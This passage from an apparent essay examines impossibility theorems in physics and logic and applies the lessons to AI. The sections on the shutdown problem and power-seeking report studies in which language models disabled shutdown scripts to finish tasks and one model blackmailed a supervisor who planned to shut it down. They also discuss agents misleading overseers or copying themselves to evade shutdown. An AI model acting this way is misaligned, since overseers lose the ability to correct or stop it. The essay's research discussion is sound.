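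The change of goal can even reverse which theorem is stronger. For certain measurements on three entangled particles, a locally causal theory predicts that the product of the three outcomes is always +1, and quantum mechanics predicts that it is always −1. This is the Greenberger–Horne–Zeilinger (GHZ) argument. One run could in principle decide between the two predictions, whereas a test of Bell's inequality needs many runs, so physicists often call GHZ the more powerful refutation of local causality. Yet a classical machine can imitate those measurements with one bit of communication, or n − 2 bits for n particles. Other measurements on three or more particles, for which the predictions are only statistical, are harder to imitate. Cuffaro thinks no plausible machine could reproduce those, though his evidence is partly conjecture. In 2013 *The device-independent outlook on quantum physics*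 reported no known quantum process whose simulation provably needs unlimited communication.

A proof that no locally causal theory describes nature leaves open whether a classical machine can produce the same data, because the builder may use a message that the theorist has to exclude. If that message is blocked, Bell's theorem limits the machine as firmly as it limits a theory. Suppose a bank buys a pair of devices that are supposed to generate secret keys from entanglement, and suspects that the manufacturer has cheated. It can test the devices far apart and demand each output before a signal could travel between them. A classical pair that relies on the message would fail. Hensen and colleagues point out that such security schemes need every loophole closed, since an adversary could exploit any that remained.

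### Three meanings of trust

"Trust" covers a similar range of goals. In the derivation of the Löbian obstacle, trust means proving in advance that the successor's reasoning is sound. Löb's theorem directly rules out only this goal.

Under a second definition, the agent only has to be willing to act on the successor's proofs. When the successor at the dam reports a proof that setting 43 is safe, the agent checks the proof and moves the gate to 43. The agent does not have to state in its own theory that such proofs are always right.

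Demski and colleagues use a third definition of trust, which doesn't involve proof or truth. One agent trusts another if it would not prefer to modify the other agent, given the opportunity. Applied to an AI system and its later versions, this definition describes whether safety properties last. Whether a person trusts an AI system in this sense is a version of the alignment problem. An AI system that trusts people in this sense has no wish to interfere when somebody comes to alter it or shut it down.

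This last definition fits what safety researchers usually worry about, but it has a gap. Trust of this kind is relative to a list of possible modifications, so an agent with no useful modifications available trusts everything. An agent with bad judgement might also be perfectly content with a dangerous successor. Löb's theorem bears on the definition only if the agent has to prove that leaving the successor alone is acceptable. An agent at the dam that weighed probabilities, and thought it very unlikely that its theory was inconsistent, could leave the faster successor as it is. (A later section takes up the tiling theorems that Demski and colleagues sketch for agents of this sort.)

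### The argument over escaping the obstacle

Morgan Rogers defended something close to the second definition in a 2021 post, *Escaping the Löbian Obstacle*. Rogers starts by distinguishing a logic from what its symbols refer to. To use a formal theory, an agent needs a mapping from the symbols to things in its environment, and soundness depends on that mapping. A chess program whose rules omit castling can follow its rules of inference perfectly and still reach false conclusions about a real game. No theory can itself guarantee that its symbols match the world. Rogers compares this to Hume's problem of induction, which is that logic alone cannot justify treating past experience as a guide to the future.

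People reason without a proof that their logic is sound, and Rogers concludes that every agent must believe, outside its logic, that its logic is sound. The agent can test this belief against experience and revise it. The belief covers proofs from any source, so an agent can hand proof search to a more powerful assistant and rely on the proofs it returns. On this view, the missing proof is not an obstacle because nobody needed it.

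Abram Demski, who later co-wrote *Understanding Trust*, objected at length in the comments. He argued that adding the belief that the logic is sound as an axiom produces a stronger theory that cannot endorse itself, so the same obstacle applies to the new theory. If the belief is not added as an axiom, he asked what it does, since an agent that holds it but otherwise follows the same rules will reject the same successors as before. He repeatedly asked for a modified agent design. He added that the obstacle concerns proofs the agent has not yet seen, not checking proofs it is given.

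Rogers accepted Löb's theorem and the 2013 proofs, and disputed only their relevance. Rogers argued that an agent that doesn't trust itself will waste time second-guessing its actions, so a definition under which no agent trusts itself must be a bad one. Rogers considered it a separate problem whether the assistant then acts on its proofs as it promised.

Much of this disagreement is about the goal. Rogers is right that Löb's theorem doesn't stop an agent from using a stronger reasoner's proofs, and for some purposes that is enough. Demski is right that Yudkowsky and Herreshoff wanted more than this, namely an agent that can approve a successor in advance and let it act alone. Demski returned to the thread much later and conceded that it had been a mistake to insist on a definition of trust that makes the obstacle unavoidable. Another commenter suggested that the two had been discussing different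 kinds of delegation, one of computation with checkable results and the other of open-ended judgement.

In the dam example, a full escape would require giving up the premise that action needs proof. The agent must have a proof before it builds the successor, and a belief outside its logic is not a proof. Belief in soundness therefore helps only if the agent may build a successor because of that belief. That rule is reasonable, and human engineers follow it, but it makes the procrastination paradox relevant again. An agent that acts because it expects a valid proof to exist, without seeing one, may keep leaving the button for its successors to press. Rogers does not discuss this. An agent that insists on reading each proof avoids the problem but must stay involved in every decision.

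### Accuracy, trust and human-level reasoning

A recent theorem makes a much broader claim about trust. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, prove that no AI system can be accurate, trusted and capable of human-level reasoning all at once. In ordinary language this sounds devastating, so the definitions matter:

- A system is accurate if it never gives a wrong answer. It may output "don't know" as often as it likes.
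- A group of people trusts the system if each of them assumes that it is accurate.
- A system reasons at human level if, whenever a person has a provably correct solution to a problem, the system has at least some chance of solving it too.

For an AI system A whose task is to decide whether a program halts on every input, Panigrahy and Sharan construct a program called Gödel_program. Its input is a program P and a record of a computation. Gödel_program checks whether the record is a genuine run of A on P that ends with the verdict "P always halts". If not, it stops. If so, it runs P on this same input and then outputs something different from P's output.

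If A is accurate, Gödel_program always halts, because it runs P only when A has correctly certified that P halts. A person who assumes that A is accurate can therefore prove in a few lines that Gödel_program halts. But A can never certify this. If it did, one could give Gödel_program its own code and the record of that certification, and it would have to output something different from its own output.

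The result depends on the definition of trust. Without it, anyone can prove only that "if A is accurate, Gödel_program halts". Trust removes the "if" by supplying A's accuracy as a premise, and the theorem holds whether that premise rests on a proof, on testing or on a mistake. The trusting party need not be human. A second AI system that assumed A's accuracy could write the same short proof, but A could do so only by assuming its own accuracy, which is self-trust again. The theorem therefore separates a system from an outsider who assumes it is accurate, and Panigrahy and Sharan say that they are not arguing for the general superiority of human reasoning. If people had only good evidence that A was accurate, they would have good evidence but no proof that Gödel_program halts, and A would not fall short of the human standard.

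That standard is also very demanding, because one unsolved problem disqualifies a system even if it outperforms every mathematician on everything else. Panigrahy and Sharan acknowledge that their result is worst-case and that such a system could still solve a vast number of interesting problems. Training a new version to handle the program the system fails on doesn't help in principle, because the same construction yields another program that the new version fails on.

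Whether the impossibility still holds when the system may sometimes be wrong depends on what "sometimes" means. It holds in the version the paper considers, where a system A answers "halts" with some probability, which must be within 0.25 of the true probability that the program halts. The new program runs A on itself many times to estimate how often A outputs "halts". If the estimate is more than half the time, the program almost always loops forever, and if it is less than half, the program almost always halts. An exact tie also leaves it running at least 90% of the time. Any positive probability that A gives is therefore wrong by more than 0.25, so A can only abstain, and the program then halts with probability at least 0.99.

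However, this relaxation still requires A to be roughly right about every program. Suppose instead that A may be completely wrong about a few programs, as any real system would be. If A certifies Gödel_program, then Gödel_program fails to halt on the input that contains the certification. A has made one mistake, but nobody has a correct proof that A failed to find. People who know that A occasionally errs could not have used its perfect accuracy as a premise. The construction no longer produces a contradiction, so this theorem does not rule out a system that is right about nearly everything and that people rely on for good reasons.

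The strict version has consequences even when running time is limited. For any time limit T, Panigrahy and Sharan construct a program that does not halt within T steps. Someone who trusts A can prove this in a few lines, but A must output "don't know" unless it runs for nearly T steps itself. They also extend the main result to checking whether a program ever enters a state that its designers have labelled harmful. No company could have an automatic reviewer that approves every harmless program and never makes a mistake. But if a reviewer abstained on a harmless program built around the reviewer's own code, and the company rejected that program to be safe, few people would think the reviewer had failed.

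The question about goals, then, is whether a system could fail to reach the goal in the theorem and still do everything its users wanted.

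## Whether the premises describe the system

A theorem can rule out exactly the goal someone has in mind and still not limit a particular system, if one of its premises is false of that system. The best-known example in physics is a proof that John von Neumann published in 1932. Many physicists believed it showed that no hidden facts about particles could explain the probabilities in quantum mechanics. One of its premises was true of everything physicists had measured, but they had no reason to expect it to be true of the hidden facts.

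### Von Neumann's proof

Quantum mechanics usually predicts only how probable each measurement result is. Von Neumann asked whether these probabilities could be averages over more precise states, much as the pressure of a gas is an average over the motions of its molecules. In such a state, every physical quantity would have a definite value. Mermin and Schack (2018), in *Homer nodded*, list his four premises, which are roughly as follows:

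1. Every physical quantity has an average value in any collection of systems, and a quantity that cannot be negative has an average that is not negative.
2. Averages add. The average of R + S is the average of R plus the average of S, even if nobody can measure R and S together.
3. Each quantity corresponds to one operator, the kind of mathematical object that represents quantities in quantum mechanics. A function of the quantity, such as its square, corresponds to the same function of the operator.
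4. The operator for R + S is the sum of the operators for R and S.

Von Neumann used these premises to derive the standard quantum rule for calculating averages. No state that follows this rule gives every quantity a definite value, so any hidden states that exist must violate at least one of the premises.

The second premise is the weak one, as the spin of an electron shows. In suitable units, spin along any direction is +1 or −1. Let X and Y be the spins along two perpendicular directions, which nobody can measure at the same time. In quantum mechanics, X + Y corresponds to √2 times the spin along the diagonal between those directions, so measuring X + Y gives √2 or −√2.

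Suppose an experimenter prepares 1,000 electrons that all have spin +1 along the diagonal. X + Y is then √2, or about 1.41, for every electron. If the experimenter measures X instead, about 854 electrons give +1 and the rest give −1, for an average of 0.71. The average of Y is also 0.71. The two averages add up to 1.41, as the premise requires.

Suppose each electron has hidden values for X, Y and X + Y. The values of X and Y are each +1 or −1, so they add up to 2, 0 or −2, never to √2. The hidden values therefore cannot follow the addition rule. Von Neumann's second premise requires them to follow it anyway, because in a state where everything is definite, a quantity's average is its value. But a theory of hidden values only needs to give the right averages over all 1,000 electrons.

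The philosopher Grete Hermann made this objection in 1935. She pointed out that the mathematics of operators guarantees the addition rule for collections of systems that share a quantum state, but not for a smaller group picked out by some new feature. Assuming that the rule holds for the smaller group means assuming that no such features affect the results, which is what von Neumann was trying to prove. Few people noticed her objection. Dardashti recounts that in 1963 Josef Jauch and Constantin Piron still described the proof as an "early and rather decisive answer" to the question of hidden variables.

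By then a counterexample, David Bohm's theory of 1952, had been in print for eleven years. In this theory, particles always have definite positions, and the wave function guides their motion. Bub (2010), in *Von Neumann's 'No Hidden Variables' Proof*, describes one of Bohm's examples, a particle at rest in a box although quantum mechanics assigns it a high energy. Measuring the particle's momentum changes the wave function, which sets the particle moving and gives it a momentum it did not have before. Since measurements in Bohm's theory do not simply reveal existing values, those values need not add up as the measured averages do.

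John Bell identified the faulty premise independently in 1966 and later called von Neumann's proof "not merely false but foolish". He constructed a simple model that gives a single spin a hidden value in every direction. But he also showed that a weaker premise, that averages add for quantities that can be measured together, is enough for an impossibility result in all but the simplest quantum systems. Bell then questioned another assumption in his own proof, that the result of a measurement does not depend on what else is measured with it. He also asked whether every hidden-variable theory has to allow influences between distant particles, as Bohm's does, and this question led to the theorem described in the previous section.

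Bub thinks Bell misread the proof. Bub reads the second premise as a definition of "R + S" for cases where nobody can measure R and S together, and a definition cannot be false. On this reading, von Neumann correctly proved a narrower claim, that the hidden properties of particles cannot be the quantities that quantum mechanics represents by operators. Bohm's theory fits this result because a particle's measured momentum is not the momentum it had before the measurement. In *Von Neumann's Impossibility Proof* (2018), Dennis Dieks similarly argues that von Neumann never claimed to rule out hidden variables altogether.

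Mermin and Schack reply that the fourth premise already defines R + S. Given that definition, the second premise is a substantive claim, which can be false of hidden states without affecting any quantum prediction. They also quote von Neumann's conclusion that quantum mechanics "would have to be objectively false" for a non-statistical description to be possible, which is hard to reconcile with the modest reading. Bub has a good case about what the mathematics establishes, but Hermann and Bell were right about the conclusion many physicists drew from it. *Hidden Variables* (2024), another defence of von Neumann, points out that Bohm's theory has no observable consequences of its own, which is why the physicist Wolfgang Pauli called it an "uncashable check". That is a reasonable complaint about Bohm's theory as physics, but the theory only has to be consistent with the facts to serve as a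 counterexample to a proof.

### Thornley's shutdown theorems

Theorems about whether AI agents will let people switch them off also depend on premises that look harmless. In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) considers how to design an agent that shuts down when someone presses a shutdown button, does not try to prevent or cause the pressing, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. In the situation he analyses, the agent can leave the button alone, try to prevent anyone from pressing it, or try to get someone to press it. Its choice affects only the probability that the button gets pressed.

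His first theorem has six conditions, which concern the agent's preferences between lotteries, meaning sets of possible futures with a probability for each:

1. Option Set Independence: the agent's preference between two lotteries does not depend on what other options it has.
2. Backward Induction: the agent predicts what it would choose at the next step, and uses the prediction to work out what its present options lead to.
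3. Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation: if two futures differ only in whether the agent tried to interfere with the button, it regards them as equally good.
4. Indifference between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries: shifting probability between equally good prospects makes no difference to the agent.
5. Transitivity: if the agent likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z.
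6. Better Chances: the agent prefers X to Y exactly when it prefers a higher chance of X, with Y as the alternative, to a lower one.

Suppose the agent would rather stay on, and interfering would lower the chance of shutdown from 50% to 10%. The sixth condition implies that it prefers the 10% chance, and the third implies that it has no objection to interfering as such, so it interferes. For the same reasons, an agent that would rather be off tries to get someone to press the button.

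The agent leaves the button alone only if it has no preference between staying on and shutting down. Thornley's second theorem shows that such cases will be rare if the agent's preferences are also complete, meaning that for any two lotteries, it either prefers one or regards them as exactly equal. In his example, an agent that discovers facts can have a short or a long future, with zero to five discoveries in either. Between futures of the same length, it prefers the one with more discoveries. The agent can be indifferent in at most six of the 36 pairs of a short and a long future, so it has a reason to interfere with the button in at least 30.

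Agents usually have to give something up to interfere with shutdown, but the third theorem suggests that patient agents will often do so. Suppose the fact-finding agent would give up 50 discoveries now to make 101 at the next step, and it places no value on being switched on for a step without discovering anything. It would then also give up the 50 discoveries to prevent a shutdown that would stop it from making the 101. Thornley concludes that useful agents who meet the conditions will often try to prevent or cause shutdown, even when they have to give up a significant amount.

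Thornley uses the theorems much as Dardashti recommends, as a list of premises that a designer might try to break. In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (2025), he gives up completeness. He proposes training agents to have preferences only between futures of the same length, so that they have no reason to run for longer or shorter. According to Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Carissa Cullen and colleagues have trained agents to behave roughly like this in small grid worlds. Thorstad objects that this makes agents less useful, because an agent that could collect far more coins by running for five steps than for two would still choose between the two lengths at random.

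### Krakovna and Kramar's theorem

Thornley starts from an agent's preferences and does not specify where they come from. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, derive preferences from training. They assume that an agent learns a goal, represented as a reward function that assigns a number to each state of the world. The agent's behaviour in training must be optimal under this function, but the function need not be the one the developers used. For example, an agent that always finds a coin at the end of a video-game level might learn to value either the coin or reaching the end of the level.

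The agent then enters a new situation, where it can shut down or carry on but cannot return to any state it visited in training. Suppose it has learned a reward function under which shutting down is best. Because the agent collects the shutdown reward only once, that reward must be higher than the reward for any state it could keep returning to. Swapping the shutdown reward with the reward for one of those repeatable states gives a new reward function. If the agent values future rewards almost as much as present ones, it does better under the new function by carrying on and collecting the larger reward repeatedly. The new function fits the training data equally well, because the swap affects only states outside that data.

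If there are n repeatable states, each function that favours shutdown has n different counterparts that favour staying on. If training is equally likely to produce any function that fits the data, as Krakovna and Kramar assume, the agent avoids shutdown with probability at least n/(n + 1), or at least 90% if there are nine repeatable states.

The result depends heavily on this indifference between reward functions, but the probabilities do not have to be exactly equal. If each counterpart is at least one third as likely as the function it came from, nine repeatable states still give odds of at least three to one that the agent will avoid shutdown. If training makes each counterpart only a thousandth as likely, the guaranteed odds fall to 9 to 1,000. Whether the theorem applies to a trained system therefore depends on how strongly training shapes behaviour in new situations.

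### Whether the theorems support fears of catastrophe

Thorstad examines the claim that it is hard to build a competent agent that would obey a shutdown request when its actions were about to cause an existential catastrophe. He argues that neither theorem supports this claim without substantial further premises.

Thorstad's objection to Thornley starts from the fact that in the theorem nobody has yet asked the agent to shut down. His dog would rather eat what it has found in the street, but drops it when told to. Similarly, an agent might prefer to keep running until someone asks it to stop, and then prefer to stop. An urgent request gives the agent evidence that carrying on could be disastrous. If the agent cares about what people want, it will also regard defying a request as worse than obeying it, which violates the third condition. The theorem can support the fear of catastrophe only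 with an added premise about how confused the agent is, or how little it cares about people's wishes.

Thorstad argues against Krakovna and Kramar that trained systems learn general features of situations and apply them to new cases, rather than treating each new situation as unrelated to what they have learned. A model that has learned not to steal garden snakes is unlikely to steal an albino snake just because none appeared in its training data. *The Veto Variable* (2026) raises a related doubt about whether agents learn a goal of this kind. It notes that Alexander Turner, whose earlier theorems Krakovna and Kramar build on, has argued that trained systems do not optimise reward.

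The best reply comes from Thornley's own discussion of the third condition. Developers could train an agent to dislike interfering with its button, but they would not know whether the dislike was broad or strong enough. An agent punished for blocking the button might learn only to avoid blocking it, and could still mislead the person about to press it, build a decoy, or make a copy of itself that ignores the button. An unusually good opportunity in deployment might also outweigh the dislike. Nobody can yet inspect a system well enough to rule out either possibility.

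Thorstad answers that developers need to train this specific dislike only if the agent is otherwise inclined to cause a catastrophe and ignore requests to stop. He is right that the theorems do not show that agents have this inclination. However, people want an off-switch largely as a backup in case an agent's values are wrong. If an agent obeys only because it cares about what people want, its obedience provides no backup when developers fail to make it care. Thorstad's own account of an agent that understands and heeds a warning therefore also needs evidence.

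### The shutdown experiments

Some evidence comes from *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026), a study from Palisade Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour. The researchers ran more than 100,000 trials with thirteen language models. Each model had to solve a series of maths problems and run a command to get the next one. Partway through, it learned that running the command again would start a script that shut it down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it answered further problems anyway, for example by disabling the script.

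Thorstad reports that the three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of trials when they had no instruction about it. When the user's message included an instruction to allow shutdown, the rate fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted in 67% of trials when the instruction was to allow shutdown even if it interrupted the task. Its rate fell to 2% when the message also included a statement that the instruction "should take priority over literally any other instruction".

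Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted* reports a very different result for Grok 4, a rise from 93% to 97% under stricter instructions. The placement of the instruction may explain the difference. Schlatter and colleagues found that models obeyed the instruction less often when it was in the system prompt, which developers usually use to set up a model, than when it was in the user's message.

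Researchers at Google DeepMind investigated an earlier version of the experiment, mainly with the company's own model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. Their paper, *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, describes a stricter test that counted a model as complying only if it ran the shutdown command immediately. Gemini did so in 7% of 1,000 runs without any warning. The rate rose to 84% when the user's message warned it that a shutdown might come and told it to comply. In the remaining runs, its written reasoning always mentioned finishing the task or saving its work.

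The researchers then told Gemini that shutdown took priority over everything else and that it should keep running the command. Gemini complied in all 1,000 runs. It also complied when they said they would wipe it and replace it with a newer model. Given the same instructions, o3 and o4-mini never resisted in 500 runs each. All three models also complied every time the shutdown request arrived after they had finished the task.

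The DeepMind team did not test Grok 4, the model that resisted most in Palisade's experiment. The team also found that Palisade's clarified instructions worked less well than its own in its set-up. The effect therefore depends heavily on wording, which is reassuring about these models' motives but less so about deploying them, since users will not always word their instructions well. Thorstad adds that the maths experiment is one study of one task in which nothing serious was at stake. In another experiment he describes, Claude 4 learned from fictional emails that a supervisor planned to shut it down and was having an affair, and it blackmailed the supervisor.

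### Whether matching behaviour confirms a theorem

A model that disables its own shutdown script does what Thornley's first theorem predicts for an agent that would rather stay on, but the theorem does not specify which models have that preference. One sentence from the user reduced o3's resistance from roughly nine trials in ten to one in fifty. The sentence may have changed the model's preferences, but in that case the theorem fits both results equally well. Showing that the theorem explains the behaviour would require measuring the model's preferences separately and checking that the model meets the theorem's six conditions. The third condition is doubtful, because a model told to allow shutdown seems to treat interfering as worse than leaving the script alone.

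Krakovna and Kramar's theorem fits the experiments less well. If training had left a model with a randomly chosen goal, that goal would usually favour staying on after the maths problems as well as during them. Yet all three of DeepMind's models shut down every time after submitting their answers. This doesn't refute the theorem, because a shutdown request was probably not new to these models in the sense the theorem requires. They had learned from huge amounts of human writing and from training to follow instructions. But in that case the theorem does not apply to them and cannot explain why they sometimes resisted.

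There are several simpler explanations. According to ScienceAlert, Palisade's researchers suggested that the models were driven to complete the assigned task. DeepMind's team blamed ambiguous instructions, and found that Gemini's output often raised the possibility that getting past the shutdown was the real puzzle. Among the runs in which Gemini failed to comply, this happened in 33% of those without a warning and 89% of those with one. A commenter on Palisade's first report, *shutdown resistance in reasoning models*, suggested that the models were behaving as though a hidden grader from their training would score them at the end.

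A commenter on the DeepMind post objected that ambiguity doesn't explain the behaviour. In the commenter's view, a model that blocks its shutdown to finish a task is reasoning as safety researchers have long predicted, and a firm instruction merely outweighs that reasoning. This fairly supports the informal argument, which Stuart Russell put as "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". But that argument doesn't depend on Thornley's six conditions or on a randomly chosen goal, so evidence for it is not evidence that those premises are true.

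Another commenter proposed a better test, in which the goal that conflicts with shutdown comes from further training instead of the prompt. One of the DeepMind researchers expected stronger resistance in that case. Experimenters could first measure the strength of the model's preference for the goal, then give the model a chance to interfere with shutdown and check whether it does so when the theorem predicts it will.

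For each premise of an impossibility theorem, one should ask what evidence there is that it holds for the particular system in the situation the theorem describes, not only in the cases people have already checked.

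## Whether a wider mathematical structure avoids the theorem

In 1967 the physicists Sidney Coleman and Jeffrey Mandula proved that two kinds of symmetry can only combine in a trivial way, and most of the people trying to combine them gave up. By 1974 three separate groups had succeeded, without finding a mistake in the proof, by using a kind of algebra that Coleman and Mandula did not consider.

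### The Coleman–Mandula theorem

A symmetry is a change that makes no difference to the laws of physics. Spacetime symmetries include moving an experiment to another place, running it at another time, rotating it and setting it in steady motion. Internal symmetries change one type of particle into another without changing its place or time. For example, the strong force, which holds atomic nuclei together, acts almost identically on protons and neutrons, so swapping them barely affects the force.

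Physicists can always put both kinds of symmetry into one list. Dardashti calls this combination trivial because the two kinds commute, which means that a rotation followed by a swap gives the same result as the swap followed by the rotation. In the 1960s physicists wanted a larger symmetry in which some of the changes did not commute.

Physicists had two reasons to look for a symmetry that combined internal symmetries with those of space and time. The first was that neutrons are about 0.1% heavier than protons. If the symmetry that swaps protons and neutrons commutes with movements in space and time, it cannot change a particle's mass, so the two masses should be equal. A swap that did not commute might explain the difference. This reason lapsed when physicists learned that protons and neutrons are made of different combinations of quarks. The second reason was to unify families of particles.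 Murray Gell-Mann and Yuval Ne'eman had used an internal symmetry to sort newly discovered particles into families, but all members of a family had the same spin. Since spin belongs to the spacetime symmetries, only a larger symmetry could join families with different spins. A scheme called SU(6) joined a family of eight with a family of ten, but it was inconsistent with relativity.

Coleman and Mandula proved the most general of several theorems against such schemes. They considered the symmetries of the S-matrix, which gives the probabilities of all the possible outcomes when particles collide, and set five conditions:

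1. The symmetries include all the spacetime symmetries of special relativity.
2. Every particle has positive energy, and only finitely many types of particle are lighter than any given mass.
3. When two particles bounce off each other, the probabilities vary smoothly with their energy and with the angle.
4. At almost every energy, any two particles that meet affect each other.
5. Each symmetry has a certain technical form, as an integral over momentum.

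Under these conditions, internal and spacetime symmetries combine only trivially. The rough argument is that when two particles collide, conservation of energy and momentum fixes almost everything except the angle at which they fly apart. A further symmetry tied to their motion would add another conserved quantity, which would restrict the angle to a few special values. This would violate the third condition, which requires the probabilities to vary smoothly.

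### Supersymmetry

Coleman and Mandula's theorem also relies on an unstated assumption that the generators of continuous symmetries form an ordinary Lie algebra. Generators represent very small steps, such as a tiny rotation. Any two generators A and B have a commutator, AB − BA, which measures how much the order of the steps matters. In an ordinary Lie algebra, this commutator must itself be a combination of generators.

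A graded Lie algebra also has "odd" generators, and two of these combine through the anticommutator, AB + BA, instead of the commutator, AB − BA. In supersymmetry, an odd generator turns a particle into one whose spin differs by half a unit, and the anticommutator of two odd generators is a movement in space and time. Changing the type of particle and moving it are therefore no longer independent, and particles with different spins can belong to one family.

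Mathematicians had known about graded Lie algebras since the mid-1950s, but nobody reached supersymmetry by looking for a gap in the theorem. According to Dardashti, Yuri Golfand and Evgeni Likhtman in Moscow were trying in 1971 to explain how the weak nuclear force distinguishes left from right. Dmitry Volkov and Vladimir Akulov in Kharkov wanted to explain the neutrino. Julius Wess and Bruno Zumino were extending a two-dimensional model from string theory to four dimensions. None of their original papers mentioned Coleman and Mandula. Wess and Zumino noticed the connection later and explained it in a footnote.

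Supersymmetry shows that the theorem does not rule out a non-trivial combination, but it does not show that nature contains one. If supersymmetry held exactly, the electron would have a partner with the same mass, which physicists would have found long ago. Any partners must be heavier, and searches at the Large Hadron Collider have not found them. The theorem still applies to the ordinary generators of a supersymmetric theory, which combine only trivially.

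The test of a logic for agents is whether an agent that uses it can do what the original theorem seemed to rule out. The logic does not have to occur in nature.

### Dropping one of Löb's conditions

The Löbian obstacle depends on a theory T whose provability sentences □φ satisfy the three Löb conditions. Two of these are that provable implications can be chained together and that □A → □□A.

The theorem is easy to avoid by redefining □ so that one of these conditions fails. Grobner (2026) gives a deliberately trivial example in *Uniformity of Consistency in Arithmetic and Gödel's Second Incompleteness Theorem*. Call a sentence provable* if T proves it and it is not the sentence 0 = 1. T can immediately prove that 0 = 1 is not provable*. Chaining fails, because A and "if A, then 0 = 1" might both be provable*, while 0 = 1 never is. But an agent learns nothing from this "consistency proof",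 since the definition guarantees the same result for an inconsistent theory.

Seth Ahrenbach's *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* makes a more serious attempt. Here □A means that an agent knows A. Whatever the agent knows is true, and it knows every theorem of the logic. But it can know A without knowing that it knows A, so the condition □A → □□A is dropped and step 3 of Löb's proof fails. The agent's beliefs cannot contradict one another, and if it believes A, it does not also believe that it fails to know A. A weaker version requires only that an agent who believes A does not know that it fails to know A. Ahrenbach considers such agents more realistic than the usual ones, who have perfect insight into their own knowledge.

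If the logic worked, an agent could affirm in general that whatever it knows is true, which is what the agent at the dam needed. But it would lose some ability to monitor itself, because it could know that a setting is safe without being able to report that it knows.

Unfortunately, dropping the condition is not enough. Löb's proof needs it only because the proof assumes □φ → φ for a single sentence φ. Ahrenbach's agent has □A → A for every sentence A, including the self-referential sentence ψ, which is equivalent to □ψ → φ. This allows a shorter argument:

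1. Suppose the agent knows ψ. Whatever it knows is true, so ψ is true.
2. ψ is equivalent to "if the agent knows ψ, then φ". So φ is true.
3. Steps 1 and 2 prove "if the agent knows ψ, then φ", which is equivalent to ψ. So ψ is a theorem.
4. The agent knows every theorem, so it knows ψ. Therefore φ is true.

Since φ can be any sentence, the logic proves every sentence. Richard Montague published an argument of this kind in 1963. Ahrenbach's proof that the logic is sound holds for a language without self-referential sentences, but he argues, reasonably, that a logic for humanlike agents has to include them.

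The argument does not affect Ahrenbach's rules for belief, because they do not require beliefs to be true. If the successor shares the agent's beliefs, the rules would let the agent rule out closing the gate at the dam, which it already believes is unsafe, but would not let it conclude that everything the successor believes is true.

A formal agent also cannot adopt such a logic just by calling its proofs knowledge. For a theory like Peano arithmetic (PA), □A → □□A is a fact about proofs that the designer cannot change. As *Mechanizing Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems and Provability Logic* (2026) points out, Gödel's second theorem implies that provability does not behave like S4, a standard logic in which whatever is known is true.

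### Willard's self-verifying theories

The logician Dan Willard instead weakens the arithmetic so that a theory can include an axiom meaning, roughly, "No one can derive a contradiction from these axioms, including this one." In 1938, Stephen Kleene showed how to write such an axiom, but adding it to ordinary arithmetic usually creates a contradiction, by an argument like Gödel's. Willard's *On the Significance of Self-Justifying Axiom Systems* (2013) describes theories weak enough to include it without contradiction.

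Willard's theories mainly give up the ability to prove that any two numbers have a product. They can still prove that any two numbers have a sum, and they can express "z is the product of x and y" and prove that z is then also the product of y and x. The loss matters because multiplication produces large numbers much faster than addition. Starting from 2, ten doublings give 2,048, whereas squaring ten times gives a number with 309 digits. Gödel's argument requires numbers that code proofs about other proofs, and these codes become very long. According to Willard, the fast growth from multiplication allows the argument to work.

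The theories also restrict how proofs can build on earlier results. In ordinary logic, someone who has proved A and "if A, then B" can conclude B, however complicated A is. Willard allows this only when A is fairly simple, roughly of the form "every number has this checkable property" or "some number has this checkable property". Chaining, the second of Löb's conditions, is therefore available only for some sentences.

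In return, such a theory can prove every theorem of PA of the form "every number has this checkable property". It can also prove that its own restricted proofs never establish both a statement of this form and its negation. An extended version proves part of the soundness schema. For each statement of the form "some number has this checkable property", it proves that if the statement has a restricted proof, the statement is true.

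This may be enough for the dam. Whether a setting is safe tomorrow depends on a definite calculation, so "this setting is safe" can be stated as "there is a completed calculation that ends in 'safe'". An agent using Willard's extended theory could then prove that any setting its successor proves safe is safe, even if the successor uses the same theory, as long as the successor uses only restricted proofs.

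The agent could not do the same for "the water will never overtop the dam on any future day", because this is a claim about every number. Willard cites a theorem that rules out the soundness schema for all claims of this form in essentially all theories weaker than PA, and Löb's theorem already rules it out for stronger ones. The extended theory has a weaker version of the schema. From a restricted proof that every number has some property, it can derive that every number smaller than the square root of some other number has the property. This covers all numbers, because every number has a square, but the theory cannot prove that every number has a square.

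A natural objection is that such theories are too weak for planning. An agent choosing between two actions at each of n steps has 2ⁿ plans to compare, and Willard's theories cannot prove that 2ⁿ exists for every n. An agent using one of them therefore could not prove that an exhaustive search finishes for plans of every length. For any particular length, though, it can reach 2ⁿ by doubling n times. Willard also shows that the theories can handle multiplication with rounding, as computers usually do it, and can give the two halves of an exact product as separate numbers. The objection is therefore strong against a general theory of planning but fairly weak against an agent with a fixed horizon.

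The theories are also hard to strengthen. Willard reports that most theories that can prove any two numbers have a product cannot prove their own consistency, even in this restricted sense. A theory with addition alone loses the ability if its proofs may use intermediate results one level more complicated. An agent might therefore have to refuse a successor with better mathematics, which is one of the main improvements it would want.

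A theory of this kind proves its consistency by assuming it as an axiom. The evidence that the axiom is true comes from Willard's proof, which uses stronger mathematics. The theory's own proof therefore gives an agent that doubts the axioms no reason to be reassured, though an agent that already accepts them can act on them.

### Weaver's notion of assertibility

In *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, the mathematician Nik Weaver keeps ordinary arithmetic and adds a notion of assertibility. A sentence is assertible if it has a perfect rational justification, whether or not anyone has written it out as a formal proof. One axiom says that if φ, then φ is assertible. Weaver leaves out the converse, that if φ is assertible, then φ, because it would guarantee the soundness of every possible justification, including those that rely on the converse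 itself. Weaver also doesn't assume that every sentence about assertibility is either true or false.

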